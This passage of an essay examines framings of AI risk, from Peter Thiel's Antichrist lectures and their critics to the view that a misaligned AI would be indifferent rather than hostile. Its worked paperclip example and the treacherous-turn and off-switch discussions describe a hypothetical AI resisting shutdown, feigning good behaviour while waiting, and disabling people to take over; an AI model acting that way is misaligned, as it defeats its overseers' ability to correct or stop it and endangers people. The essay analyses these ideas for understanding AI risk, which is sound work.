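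This Christian story as a whole passes all four parts of the test for cosmic dualism. It has two opposed powers in God and Satan, an adversary who wills evil, the certain victory of Christ, and a divided humanity. Hutchinson says he is ready for the rapture, when he expects Christ to take believers out of the world, and that he worries about the people who aren't. But AI is not one of the two powers, so even people who believe in evil beings give little support to the claim that people fear AI as one.

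### From fear to world government

Lennox says that a world-famous technologist, whom he does not name, agreed with him that technology is leading towards a totalitarian world state under a dictator, and that Scripture appears to predict something similar. Lennox sees the danger largely in what the technology makes possible, because face recognition and schemes like China's social credit system give governments the means of total control, which some government may then use. Thiel fears the same world state but thinks people will accept it because they are afraid of technology.

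Thiel, a Protestant, co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In autumn 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Phones were not allowed in the room, but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* summarizes the lectures, and Jay Michaelson's *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* quotes long passages from them. Thiel lectured again in Rome in March 2026, and he has written two essays with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things.

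Thiel's argument begins with dangers he accepts as real. PJ Media (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal review of the lectures, lists nuclear war, environmental disaster, engineered bioweapons and AI-guided killer robots. In a passage Michaelson quotes, Thiel takes the words "knowledge shall be increased" in the Book of Daniel to mean scientific progress. He says such progress could end disease but also gives people the means to destroy themselves.

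In Thiel's account, the Antichrist exploits the fear that these dangers produce. In an interview quoted in Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?* (2026), Thiel said that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking "nonstop" about Armageddon (the final battle) and existential risk. People terrified of a world war want peace on any terms and don't think hard about the details, which makes an unjust peace more likely. Thiel says the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians 5:3.

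The demand for safety then becomes a demand for world government, because no country can protect itself by giving up a weapon that its rivals keep. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, Thiel and Wolfe trace this reasoning to the atomic bomb. A 1946 propaganda film, *One World or None?*, called for worldwide control of atomic energy, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. Thiel and Wolfe restate the film's question as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" In the lectures, Thiel also said that the Antichrist would ride Leviathan "to take over the world", using Thomas Hobbes's name for a state powerful enough to frighten people into cooperating.

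Thiel concludes that the world government is the Antichrist's. He defines the Antichrist as "an evil king or tyrant or anti-messiah who appears in the end times". He also thinks an "Antichrist-like system", defined by tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, is already partly in place. He complains that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money" and connects this with the mark of the beast, without which nobody can buy or sell.

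Thiel's views on economics make the conclusion more urgent. He has argued for years that technological progress outside computing has slowed, and he blames overregulation and a general fear of science, among other things. In the lectures he called stagnation and existential risk "complementary", because the risk pushes society to stop inventing and also distracts it from the harm of having stopped. In a 2022 interview he said more mildly that people should be at least as scared of the Antichrist as of Armageddon.

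The early part of Thiel's argument, without the theology, is a familiar and reasonable warning about emergency powers. Governments do gain authority by pointing to danger, and his example of the American Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a fair one. The step to world government is much weaker, because states have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 through deterrence, treaties and inspections without forming a world state. Thiel could answer that AI is harder to inspect than a reactor, so an effective ban would need far more intrusive powers. That is a serious objection to some proposals for controlling AI, but it does not depend on any belief about the Antichrist.

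The *Voyages* essay supports the argument almost entirely with fiction. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), scientists on a hidden island command nature so completely that they could rule the world. Thiel and Wolfe identify one of the islanders, Joabin, as the Antichrist. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, the billionaire Ozymandias kills millions of people in New York with a fake alien, which scares the Americans and Soviets into a common government. In Eiichiro Oda's pirate manga *One Piece*, a World Government has suppressed an old technology for centuries. Across these stories, the Antichrist changes from the master of science into its enemy. Thiel made the same contrast in San Francisco, where he said that the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been a Dr. Strangelove doing "evil crazy science", while today's is a Luddite.

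Ozymandias is a poor model for a person who warns about AI, because he knows his aliens don't exist. The comparison works only if the danger from AI is a fraud or a pretext, but Thiel accepts that the dangers of technology are real.

### Whom Thiel called legionnaires

In the second San Francisco lecture, Thiel applied the theory to living people. He said that "the legionnaires of the Antichrist like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Greta Thunberg" argue for a world government to stop science. Yudkowsky and Bostrom write about the risk from superintelligence, and Thunberg is a Swedish climate campaigner. The word "legionnaires" makes all three followers of the Antichrist. In another passage, which Michaelson prints, Thiel came closer to identifying two of them with the Antichrist. He said that the Antichrist of this century is "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Thunberg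 or Yudkowsky. He was describing a type of person, and did not claim that either of them is the final Antichrist.

Thiel's account of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom want is a caricature, since neither has proposed stopping all science, but it has some basis. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which states would enforce by military means if necessary. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers whether some future technology could be so destructive that only intensive policing and much stronger global governance would protect civilization from it. People who distrust governments have good reason to be alarmed by such ideas.

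It is unclear from Thiel's published words whether the legionnaires know whom they are serving. In the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) calls them the Antichrist's "unwitting infantry", but the phrase is Lichtenberg's own. His reading is plausible, because Thiel's theory depends on frightened people who don't look closely at what they are asking for, and Thiel seems to have judged another opponent in a similar way. According to National Catholic Reporter, he accused Pope Leo XIV at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026 of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". He reasoned that American policymakers might listen to the pope's calls for AI regulation while China's leaders would not.

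Thiel's word "legionnaires" can describe people who know what they are doing, which would make them villains. It can also describe unwitting people, in which case Thiel is accusing them of a disastrous mistake, and only whoever exploits it has evil intentions.

Michaelson lists Marc Andreessen with Thunberg and Yudkowsky as one of Thiel's lesser antichrists. But the name appears only in Michaelson's summary, not in the passages he quotes, and Reason's account of the recordings doesn't mention Andreessen. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who, like Thiel, has backed Trump, would also be a strange choice, since he is one of the loudest opponents of slowing AI down. This evidence is too weak to justify repeating the claim.

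### Rome and Pope Benedict

The Rome lectures were also closed, but their location near the Vatican attracted attention. Yuin Labs' *Termites* names the organisers as an Italian Catholic cultural association and the Cluny Institute, based at the Catholic University of America. Early reports placed the event at the Angelicum, the pontifical university where Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis, but the university quickly denied organising it. The message had changed little since San Francisco. Denison Forum summarizes it as a warning that the Antichrist will use nuclear war, climate change and, perhaps above all, AI to promise security in return for devotion.

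Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), argues that Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, believed he was living in the end times and hinted at it for decades before saying so plainly. Its evidence ranges from his early study of the medieval theologian Bonaventure to remarks from his retirement, including a letter in which he wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* finds the case convincing, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) holds that Thiel misunderstands Benedict.

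The essay does describe an Antichrist who is a man of peace, taken from a story that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist writes a bestseller called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity* and says that Christ brought the sword but he will bring peace. Thiel and Wolfe compare him with Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian whose "World Ethos" project sought peace among nations through dialogue among religions. They suggest that Benedict had Küng in mind.

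Press accounts have attributed claims to the essay that it does not make. Lichtenberg presents it as a portrait of a technocrat who builds harmonized regulatory regimes, but Thiel and Wolfe write nothing about regulators. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. National Catholic Reporter writes that Thiel insinuated that Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure. Thiel and Wolfe write that it is tempting to think Benedict believed this, but they conclude that he "suspected somebody else". Thiel connects AI safety with the Antichrist in his lectures and interviews, not in the essay.

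### Who restrains whom

If the Antichrist is a world state, something must be holding it back. Thiel identifies this as the *katechon*, the unnamed restrainer of 2 Thessalonians. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, he described it as a mysterious force that "holds back the totalitarian one-world state".

Thiel took the idea of the restrainer from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, and learned of it through the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) traces its history. Early Christian writers thought the restrainer was the Roman Empire. Schmitt added modern figures, including the Emperor Franz Joseph, whose mere existence slowed the collapse of Austria-Hungary, and the Czechoslovak president Tomáš Masaryk,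 who helped keep communism out of central Europe. Schmitt most dreaded a single world under one economic and technical plan. Michaelson says Schmitt also cast Hitler as a restrainer, which shows how much wickedness people can excuse in a restrainer if everything depends on his success.

Thiel called the United States "the natural candidate for Katechon and Antichrist". He sees it as the centre of both the coming world state and the resistance to it. When someone asked whether Donald Trump might be the restrainer, he hedged. The critic in Genealogies of Modernity complains that this kind of restrainer becomes a double of the Antichrist. Thiel might accept that description of American power, but it gives his audience no way to tell which of the two they are supporting.

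The Canadian theologian Douglas Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, thinks that Thiel's real restrainer is the technology entrepreneur, who innovates too fast for any world government to keep up. Farrow also notes that from the time of Constantine to the end of Christendom, Christians commonly connected the *katechon*, or restrainer, with rulers who use the sword to punish wrongdoers. On that older reading, law restrains lawlessness, so an official who stopped a company from releasing a dangerous AI system would have at least as good a claim to the title as the company's investors. Association of Catholics in Ireland's *Desacralize the Katechon* argues against anyone claiming the title and for removing the idea's sacred aura altogether.

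Because the restrainer can fail, the near-term outcome depends on people. Thiel told his San Francisco audience that the choices were theirs to make. On this point he sounds more like Yudkowsky, who also warns people in the hope that they will change course, than like Lennox, who is sure how the story ends.

### The replies

Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised Pope Francis on AI, responded to the Rome lectures while they were still in the news. Cesarale and Pasquinelli report that he compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change". Benanti's essay is titled, in French, "The American heresy: must we burn Peter Thiel?", and in their second essay Thiel and Wolfe complain of a priest who wondered publicly whether Thiel should burn at the stake. The question echoes the title of Simone de Beauvoir's essay on the Marquis de Sade, *Must We Burn Sade?*, and is surely not a proposal. Thiel concedes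 that the heresy in question was political, against "the liberal consensus".

Michaelson attacks Thiel's reading of the Bible, and on the main verse he is right. In 1 Thessalonians 5, "peace and safety" is what complacent people say just before destruction surprises them, rather than anybody's slogan. The righteous, whom the letter calls children of light, see the destruction coming, so Michaelson concludes that Thiel has reversed the passage's meaning. A person who warns of an AI catastrophe would be closer to the children of light than to the deceiver. Thiel could instead cite Solovyov, whose Antichrist does seduce the world with peace, so the peace-loving deceiver does appear in Christian literature, though not in this verse.

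Farrow objects first to the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" Thiel and Wolfe think a Christian should answer "Neither", and pray for new miracles and new technologies. Farrow replies that nobody can choose between the two, because in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his fate there. He also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus Christ. "Deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian," he writes. The end of the *Voyages* essay partly supports his criticism. It expresses childlike faith that someone will reveal a narrow way between anarchy and tyranny, but that person is Eiichiro Oda, who has not yet finished his manga.

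Denison Forum, an evangelical organisation, finds it ironic that Thiel would be a suspect under his own description of the Antichrist. He says that the Antichrist will come to power by making people obsessed with fear, and he travels from city to city giving lectures about the end of the world. The Forum advises Christians to stop looking for clues and to live without fear, because Jesus will defeat the Antichrist whatever happens.

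Other critics think the theology is a cover for Thiel's own interests. David Gibson of Fordham University told National Catholic Reporter that the remark about Leo shows how Thiel feels about anyone who would "set any limits on what Peter Thiel wants". Lichtenberg calls the Antichrist of the lectures "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", since Palantir depends on light oversight of surveillance technology and Thiel has backed many AI companies. He also thinks the theory prevents debate, because if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed.

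Cesarale and Pasquinelli go further and call the lectures a marketing cover for selling intelligence work to private companies. In their view, the Antichrist is a decoy and Thiel's real enemy is China. They offer good evidence that his politics and his business developed together. At a Stanford conference in 2004, about a year after he co-founded Palantir, Thiel argued that secret coordination among the world's intelligence services would do more for an American-led peace than the United Nations. But they also write that we can know what Thiel discussed without recovering the content of the lectures, which is a risky way to interpret anyone. In the recordings, he names the United States itself as the likely home of the world state, which doesn't fit the theory that "Antichrist" is a code word for China.

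There is good evidence that Thiel is sincere. He has studied these questions since at least 2004, and in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* he agreed with his interviewer that Christians have a duty to watch for signs of the Antichrist and now neglect it. His friend and colleague Joe Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, admits that the subject sounds wacky but asks readers to consider a thinker he has known for almost twenty-five years. A friend's praise is weaker evidence than the view of the church historian Massimo Faggioli, who calls the second essay "extreme" but also told National Catholic Reporter that Thiel "truly believes that we are in the end times". Lecturing about the Antichrist is also not obviously good for an investor's business, and *South Park* has already mocked Thiel for it.

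Insincerity would not refute Thiel's argument. An oil company may be right that a climate law is badly drafted, and we can check by reading the law. But Thiel's interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, especially where his conduct seems to contradict them. He lists financial surveillance among the marks of an Antichrist-like system, yet his company sells governments tools to analyse data about their populations. Michaelson thinks Thiel's idea of the restrainer explains this apparent contradiction, because whoever fights the Antichrist has to become a bit like him.

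### The tower without a villain

Pope Leo XIV compares the present to a different biblical story, the Tower of Babel, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In Genesis, people who share one language try to build a tower to heaven and make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. The pope warns of a future that shuts out God and treats other people as a means. In a passage that Mint quotes, he calls this "an ancient and ever-new temptation that today takes on a technical guise".

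The Babel story has no Antichrist or demonic leader, and its tower is an ordinary brick building. The builders go wrong through an ambition that anyone might share, so the encyclical can use the story to warn AI developers without counting them among the damned. In Norbert Wiener's terms, this evil is Augustinian, a weakness in the builders themselves. The encyclical therefore shows that a Christian can criticize AI in biblical language without describing a war between good and evil.

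The pope takes the tower to stand for technology, but Thiel could use the Babel story too. Its builders are a united humanity with a single project, and God's remedy is to divide them into many peoples. Someone who shares Thiel's fear of world government could easily take the builders' unity to stand for a global regulator.

### When the same costume fits everyone

The role of the Antichrist can be given to either side even more easily. An AI company resembles the deceiver who imitates God if it promises to end disease and death and offers a machine that seems to know everything, and Lennox already complains that people are treating AI as an object of worship. A campaigner who promises to save the world from that machine through an international treaty resembles the false peacemaker in Solovyov. Thiel can be cast in the role too. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that Palantir's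 surveillance technology could be a tool for the Antichrist, and Farrow compares the secretive "tech lords" to a sinister scientific institute in a novel by C. S. Lewis. Thiel and Wolfe themselves remark that "everybody who thinks about the Antichrist for long enough identifies a specific candidate".

The description of the Antichrist can be fitted to the developer, the regulator and the investor, so it can't help anyone decide which of them is dangerous. If Thiel's lectures aren't evidence that Yudkowsky serves an evil power, then a chatbot's resemblance to the image of the beast isn't evidence against the chatbot either. Both sides have to argue from claims that someone could check, such as claims about how likely a catastrophe is or whether enforcing a limit on AI training would require a world government.

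Thiel's version also moves all the evil to human beings and their institutions. His AI has no will, and it is often just one of the technologies that frightened people want to stop. His lectures are therefore a clear case of AI as the occasion for a story of good against evil, told by someone who thinks the warnings have gone too far. The story divides humanity into people who build and people who would make them stop. McGinn's early preachers told their congregations to look for the Antichrist in themselves first, and that advice would apply to both groups.

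## The view that a misaligned AI would be indifferent and not hostile

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whom Thiel called legionnaires of the Antichrist, have argued for years that the AI they fear would not hate anyone. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. He was imagining an AI that had invented machines able to build things atom by atom. Such an AI would not bother with robot armies or blackmail. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and people would die unless it deliberately chose an arrangement that kept them alive.

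In that sentence, the lack of love matters more than the lack of hatred, because an AI that cared about people would not take their atoms. The indifference framing says that a misaligned AI would destroy people because its goals leave them out. It is closer to Augustine than to the Manichaeans in tracing the danger to something the AI lacks. The framing rests on two theses that Bostrom defined.

### Intelligence without goodness or hatred

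The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) defines it in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A mind could have an enormous amount of this skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

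Bostrom introduces the thesis with a warning against imagining machines as people. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant alien insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that the insect would too. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than such an alien, because the alien would at least have evolved. An evolved social creature might well feel loyalty to its group or resent those who cheat it. An artificial mind need not care about loyalty or cheating, so a writer who makes it hateful has to explain where the hatred came from.

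But the thesis doesn't rule out hatred. If a mind can have almost any goal, it could want to torture people, as the computer in Harlan Ellison's story does. Bostrom is claiming only that such minds could exist, and he says in a footnote that this doesn't make any particular goal easy to build in. He also allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models are not copies of brains, but they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of malice. Only tests on real models can show how much of it they have picked up.

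Many people object that a truly intelligent being would work out what is right and do it. One of Bostrom's answers draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning moral facts would not change what a machine wants. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. There may also be moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, but a machine might lack whatever is needed to grasp them and still be very good at getting what it wants.

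Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend. The thesis implies little about which goals real AI systems will have, but it does refute the assumption that they will become kinder as they become more intelligent. Even some people who doubt the larger argument accept this. The economist Caplan (2016), replying to Yudkowsky's summary of the case, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

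### Different goals, the same means

Orthogonality means that a machine could have almost any final goal, but instrumental convergence lets us guess at some of the means it would seek, and Bostrom lists five. An agent that wants to bring something about in the future will usually do better if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, since its future self would then work for something else. The other three are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, which help with nearly any project.

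Modest goals don't necessarily remove these reasons. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent continues if it has nothing better to do and using the resources has no downside for it.

On this view, human beings are relevant to a misaligned AI because they are made of matter it could use and because they might interfere with it. Neither fact gives it a reason to dislike them, and both apply whether it is calculating pi or making paperclips.

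Bostrom limits the thesis in ways that popular versions tend to omit. It predicts only that an agent will have certain reasons, not how it will act on them. Grabbing resources may be a bad idea for an agent with powerful rivals. And an agent will help people for as long as that is the best way to reach its goal.

### A worked example with paperclips

An invented example shows how a machine could attack people because doing so helps it reach its goal. Suppose its only goal is to make paperclips. If it leaves people alone, there is a 30% chance that they will switch it off before it has made any. Otherwise it will make 1,000,000, so its expected output is 700,000. It could instead try to disable people first, which would reduce its output by 10,000 paperclips and would work with probability *s*. If the attempt fails, it makes nothing, so its expected output is 990,000 × *s*.

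| Situation | Leaving people alone | Disabling them | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.60, 30% risk of switch-off | 700,000 | 594,000 | Cooperates |
| *s* = 0.95, 30% risk of switch-off | 700,000 | 940,500 | Attacks |
| *s* = 0.95, 5% risk of switch-off | 950,000 | 940,500 | Cooperates |

With a 30% risk of switch-off, the machine goes from leaving people in peace to fighting them when *s* passes 700,000 ÷ 990,000, or about 0.71. Its goal is the same in both cases and doesn't mention human beings. What might be called its hostility depends as much on what people are likely to do as on the machine itself. In the last row, people are unlikely to switch it off, and it leaves them in peace even though it would almost certainly win a fight.

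Suppose the machine can also plan ahead. Its chance of success is 0.60 today but will rise to 0.95 as people connect it to more factories and networks, and there is a 10% chance that they will switch it off in the meantime. Waiting and then attacking yields 0.9 × 940,500, or 846,450 paperclips on average, which is better than attacking now (594,000) or never attacking (700,000). People who knew about this plan would switch the machine off at once, so it makes itself useful and gives no cause for alarm while it waits.

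Bostrom described a simple form of this change in 2012. A machine that wants decimals of pi cooperates until destroying humanity would yield more decimals, and then its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". The machine in that passage need not have been pretending. Bostrom added the pretence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the idea the treacherous turn. If a machine might be pretending, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of safety, since systems with friendly and unfriendly goals would both behave well.

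The example supports the indifference framing, because the machine's choices in it don't depend on hatred. But it also shows why critics keep seeing a devil in these stories. A machine that hides its plan and waits behaves like Norbert Wiener's Manichaean devil. If engineers make it harder for the machine to attack, *s* falls and it goes back to waiting. It is an adversary in the sense that its goals conflict with ours, and anyone trying to contain it would have to treat it much like an enemy who hated them.

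A malicious agent would still differ from an indifferent one because it will give something up to cause harm, as Ellison's computer does when it spends its time and power on torture. The paperclip machine wouldn't give up a single paperclip to make anyone suffer, and it would stop an attack that no longer led to more paperclips. This difference appears mostly after the attack has begun, when it is of little use to the victims.

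### Would indifference be enough to kill everyone?

In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues against the hope that a machine with no feelings about humanity might disable people without killing them, take what it wanted and leave them alone. He responds to a series of objections.

Soares starts with the energy stored in living things. Burning them would let the AI think or build faster, and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them away. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but he says he hasn't checked the calculation for years.

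Soares argues that the AI would probably want the sun's energy as well as Earth's, and that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun in solar collectors. Even if Earth's energy is trivial compared with what is available elsewhere, the AI wouldn't have to choose between them. Collecting energy on Earth would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more than it used.

As a separate reason, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them for ever. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. This reason fits the word "indifferent" a little awkwardly, since the AI would be paying close attention to people, though without concern for their welfare.

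Another objection is that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful, and that the number of horses fell sharply once we had cars. An advanced AI might trade with people for a time, but it would stop when it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Some horses are still around because people like them, and Soares accepts that an AI that cared about people and enjoyed having them around wouldn't kill them. He sees this as the only exception, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

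An AI might still care about us a little. Soares says only that he thinks instilling even a tiny amount of the right kind of care is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. His post therefore shows at most that an AI would kill us if it were completely indifferent to us. He repeats this conditional claim several times in the comments, with some irritation.

Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher on AI alignment, disputes that condition. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. When sparing people requires giving up so little, even a very faint preference for doing so would be enough. People routinely spend more than a trillionth of what they have on things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in.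 He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano still thinks a takeover might well kill billions, but he puts the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%.

His alternative causes of death are less innocent than indifference. He thinks people are most likely to die in a war between AI systems, each of which needs resources quickly to beat the other. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover, for instance by carrying out threats to make humans back down. Or an AI might have preferences that are incompatible with our survival. For example, he says it may "just not like humans very much". He considers pure indifference possible but less likely than any of these. So indifference is the standard account among people who fear AI, but at least one serious researcher leaves some room for dislike.

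Soares replied that he doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He conceded that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but said it would then build its own improved version of us, which he would not count as survival.

He and Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, one of the online answers that accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences would probably interfere with this one, just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. The AI might also interpret the phrase badly. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, hold people to the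 values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or decide that all animals count equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

The illustrations make plausible the book's claim that a slightly caring AI would produce a future nobody wants. They give less support to its claim that everyone dies, because people survive in several of them. They fit the view that a misaligned AI would be indifferent, since even the AI that ruins human life by granting wishes has no ill will towards anyone.

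### Pinker, LeCun and the drive to dominate

Some critics think that even without the hatred, the story still gives the machine a human lust for power. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complained that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He saw no reason why a superhuman robot would want to depose its masters or take over the world, since intelligence is different from motivation. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced the drive to dominate back to evolution. They argued that machines never had to survive and compete as our ancestors did, so they have no survival instinct and no urge to rule unless somebody puts one in.

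Pinker's premise is close to the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom both separate intelligence from goals and warn against reading human passions into machines, but they disagree about instrumental convergence. Bostrom objects even to the word "drive", the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's term for the tendencies that advanced AI systems would share, because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most of them do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals.

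The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave LeCun a similar answer in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He described a robot that values only fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would stop that person, the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no instinct for survival and no wish for power. In Russell's example, pressing the button uses no resources and always works, so the robot presses it however small the risk of being interrupted. The paperclip machine's attack would use resources and might fail, so the machine sometimes cooperates.

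This refutes the original objection, but LeCun replied with a better one, that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. The arithmetic of the paperclip example supports him. If the machine also counted disabling people as a loss of 300,000 paperclips, disabling them would bring at most 690,000, and the machine would leave them alone however sure it was of winning. But the penalty would have to cover every other way of avoiding the switch, such as lying to the operator or running a copy of itself elsewhere. Engineers would also have to build the penalty reliably into a system whose goals they shape through training rather than write by hand. By this point, both sides agree that the machine could be dangerous without a lust for power, but they disagree about how hard it is to engineer a safe one.

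Russell's robot example doesn't address one version of Pinker's complaint. The examples all assume a machine that pursues one thing without limit and calculates every step. This is also an assumption about the machine's psychology, though a different psychology from an alpha male's. Christiano suspects that most minds don't have such simple and coherent preferences, and he accuses Soares of having "wildly overconfident psychological models of advanced AI". A critic can reasonably ask why a real system would resemble the paperclip machine, and neither of Bostrom's theses settles that.

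### A universe without an enemy

Yudkowsky sees nature as a whole much as he sees AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this attitude in a series of essays called "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Carlsmith (2024), who is worried about AI himself, gives what he considers the shortest argument for the danger in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*. He argues that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than people, and that this is scary. He admits that the logic is very far from airtight, but the argument does not require the second species to be evil.

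In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's attitude "deep atheism". An ordinary atheist stops believing in a good God, while a deep atheist also stops trusting nature and intelligence to be good on their own. Carlsmith compares this attitude with Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among bears until one ate him. Herzog saw the "overwhelming indifference of Nature" in the story, and the bear is a fair picture of what Yudkowsky fears, which is something that kills you without being hostile to you.

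Carlsmith contrasts this with a Christian account of suffering in the wild. As he understands the theologian David Bentley Hart and the writer C. S. Lewis, they blame it on demons, who freely chose to fall. Yudkowsky faced the same problem when his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. He wrote that he would call the death evil if any mind had caused or permitted it, but "I do not believe the universe to be evil". Critics accuse Yudkowsky, among others, of retelling a war between good and evil, but here he considers the idea of a hostile universe and rejects it.

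Carlsmith reconstructs a reason to expect indifference in particular. If no God ties what exists to what is good, then something we know nothing about probably isn't good, because only rather special arrangements of the world are good. But being actively bad is special too, so a randomly chosen thing will most likely be neither, which Carlsmith calls "blank". He describes this argument as far from rigorous and expects evidence to replace it quickly. It also applies badly to a mind that people have trained for years on their own writing, because such a mind is far from randomly chosen.

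Carlsmith also considers a superintelligence that learns all the objective moral truths, if there are any, but isn't moved by them. He remarks that it would know the good and turn away from it, as the demons did. Of the versions of misalignment he discusses, this one is closest to the traditional devil, but the machine would be ignoring goodness in order to make paperclips, whereas Satan opposes it.

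Other people's retellings can blur the line between indifference and hostility. In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) defines deep atheism as the view that reality is fundamentally "hostile or indifferent" to human flourishing, which treats the two as interchangeable. Yudkowsky's own feelings blur the line too. He wrote after Yehuda's death that he would storm heaven in rage if there were a God to blame, and that because there isn't, he is angry at the way the world is arranged. Wiener would probably have recognised this mood of being at war without an enemy.

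In the last essay of his series, Carlsmith worries that such distrust can push people towards ever greater control over whatever is different from them. He also notices that in Yudkowsky's story the humans and the AIs both want extreme control over the universe. Soares makes a similar point in a parable that he and Yudkowsky reprint online. To a machine that wants only titanium cubes, people who fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations would look just as single-minded as the machine looks to us. The two sides differ in what they value, but neither in this story is the party of darkness the way the children of falsehood are at Qumran.

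### Hanson's charge of prejudice

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the hostility is on the human side, and that people who fear AI are "othering" it, treating it as an alien enemy because it is different. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, which our ignorance of future AI makes worse. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong to describe this attitude.

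Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that our descendants were never going to share our values. Human cultures have changed enormously over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly follows technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to become more than fifty times faster within about a century. If he is right, people alive today could come into conflict with more powerful human descendants whose values are foreign to them. The usual AI scenario replaces those descendants with machines, makes the change more sudden and puts a single AI in charge. Hanson asks whether it can matter so much that the descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting.

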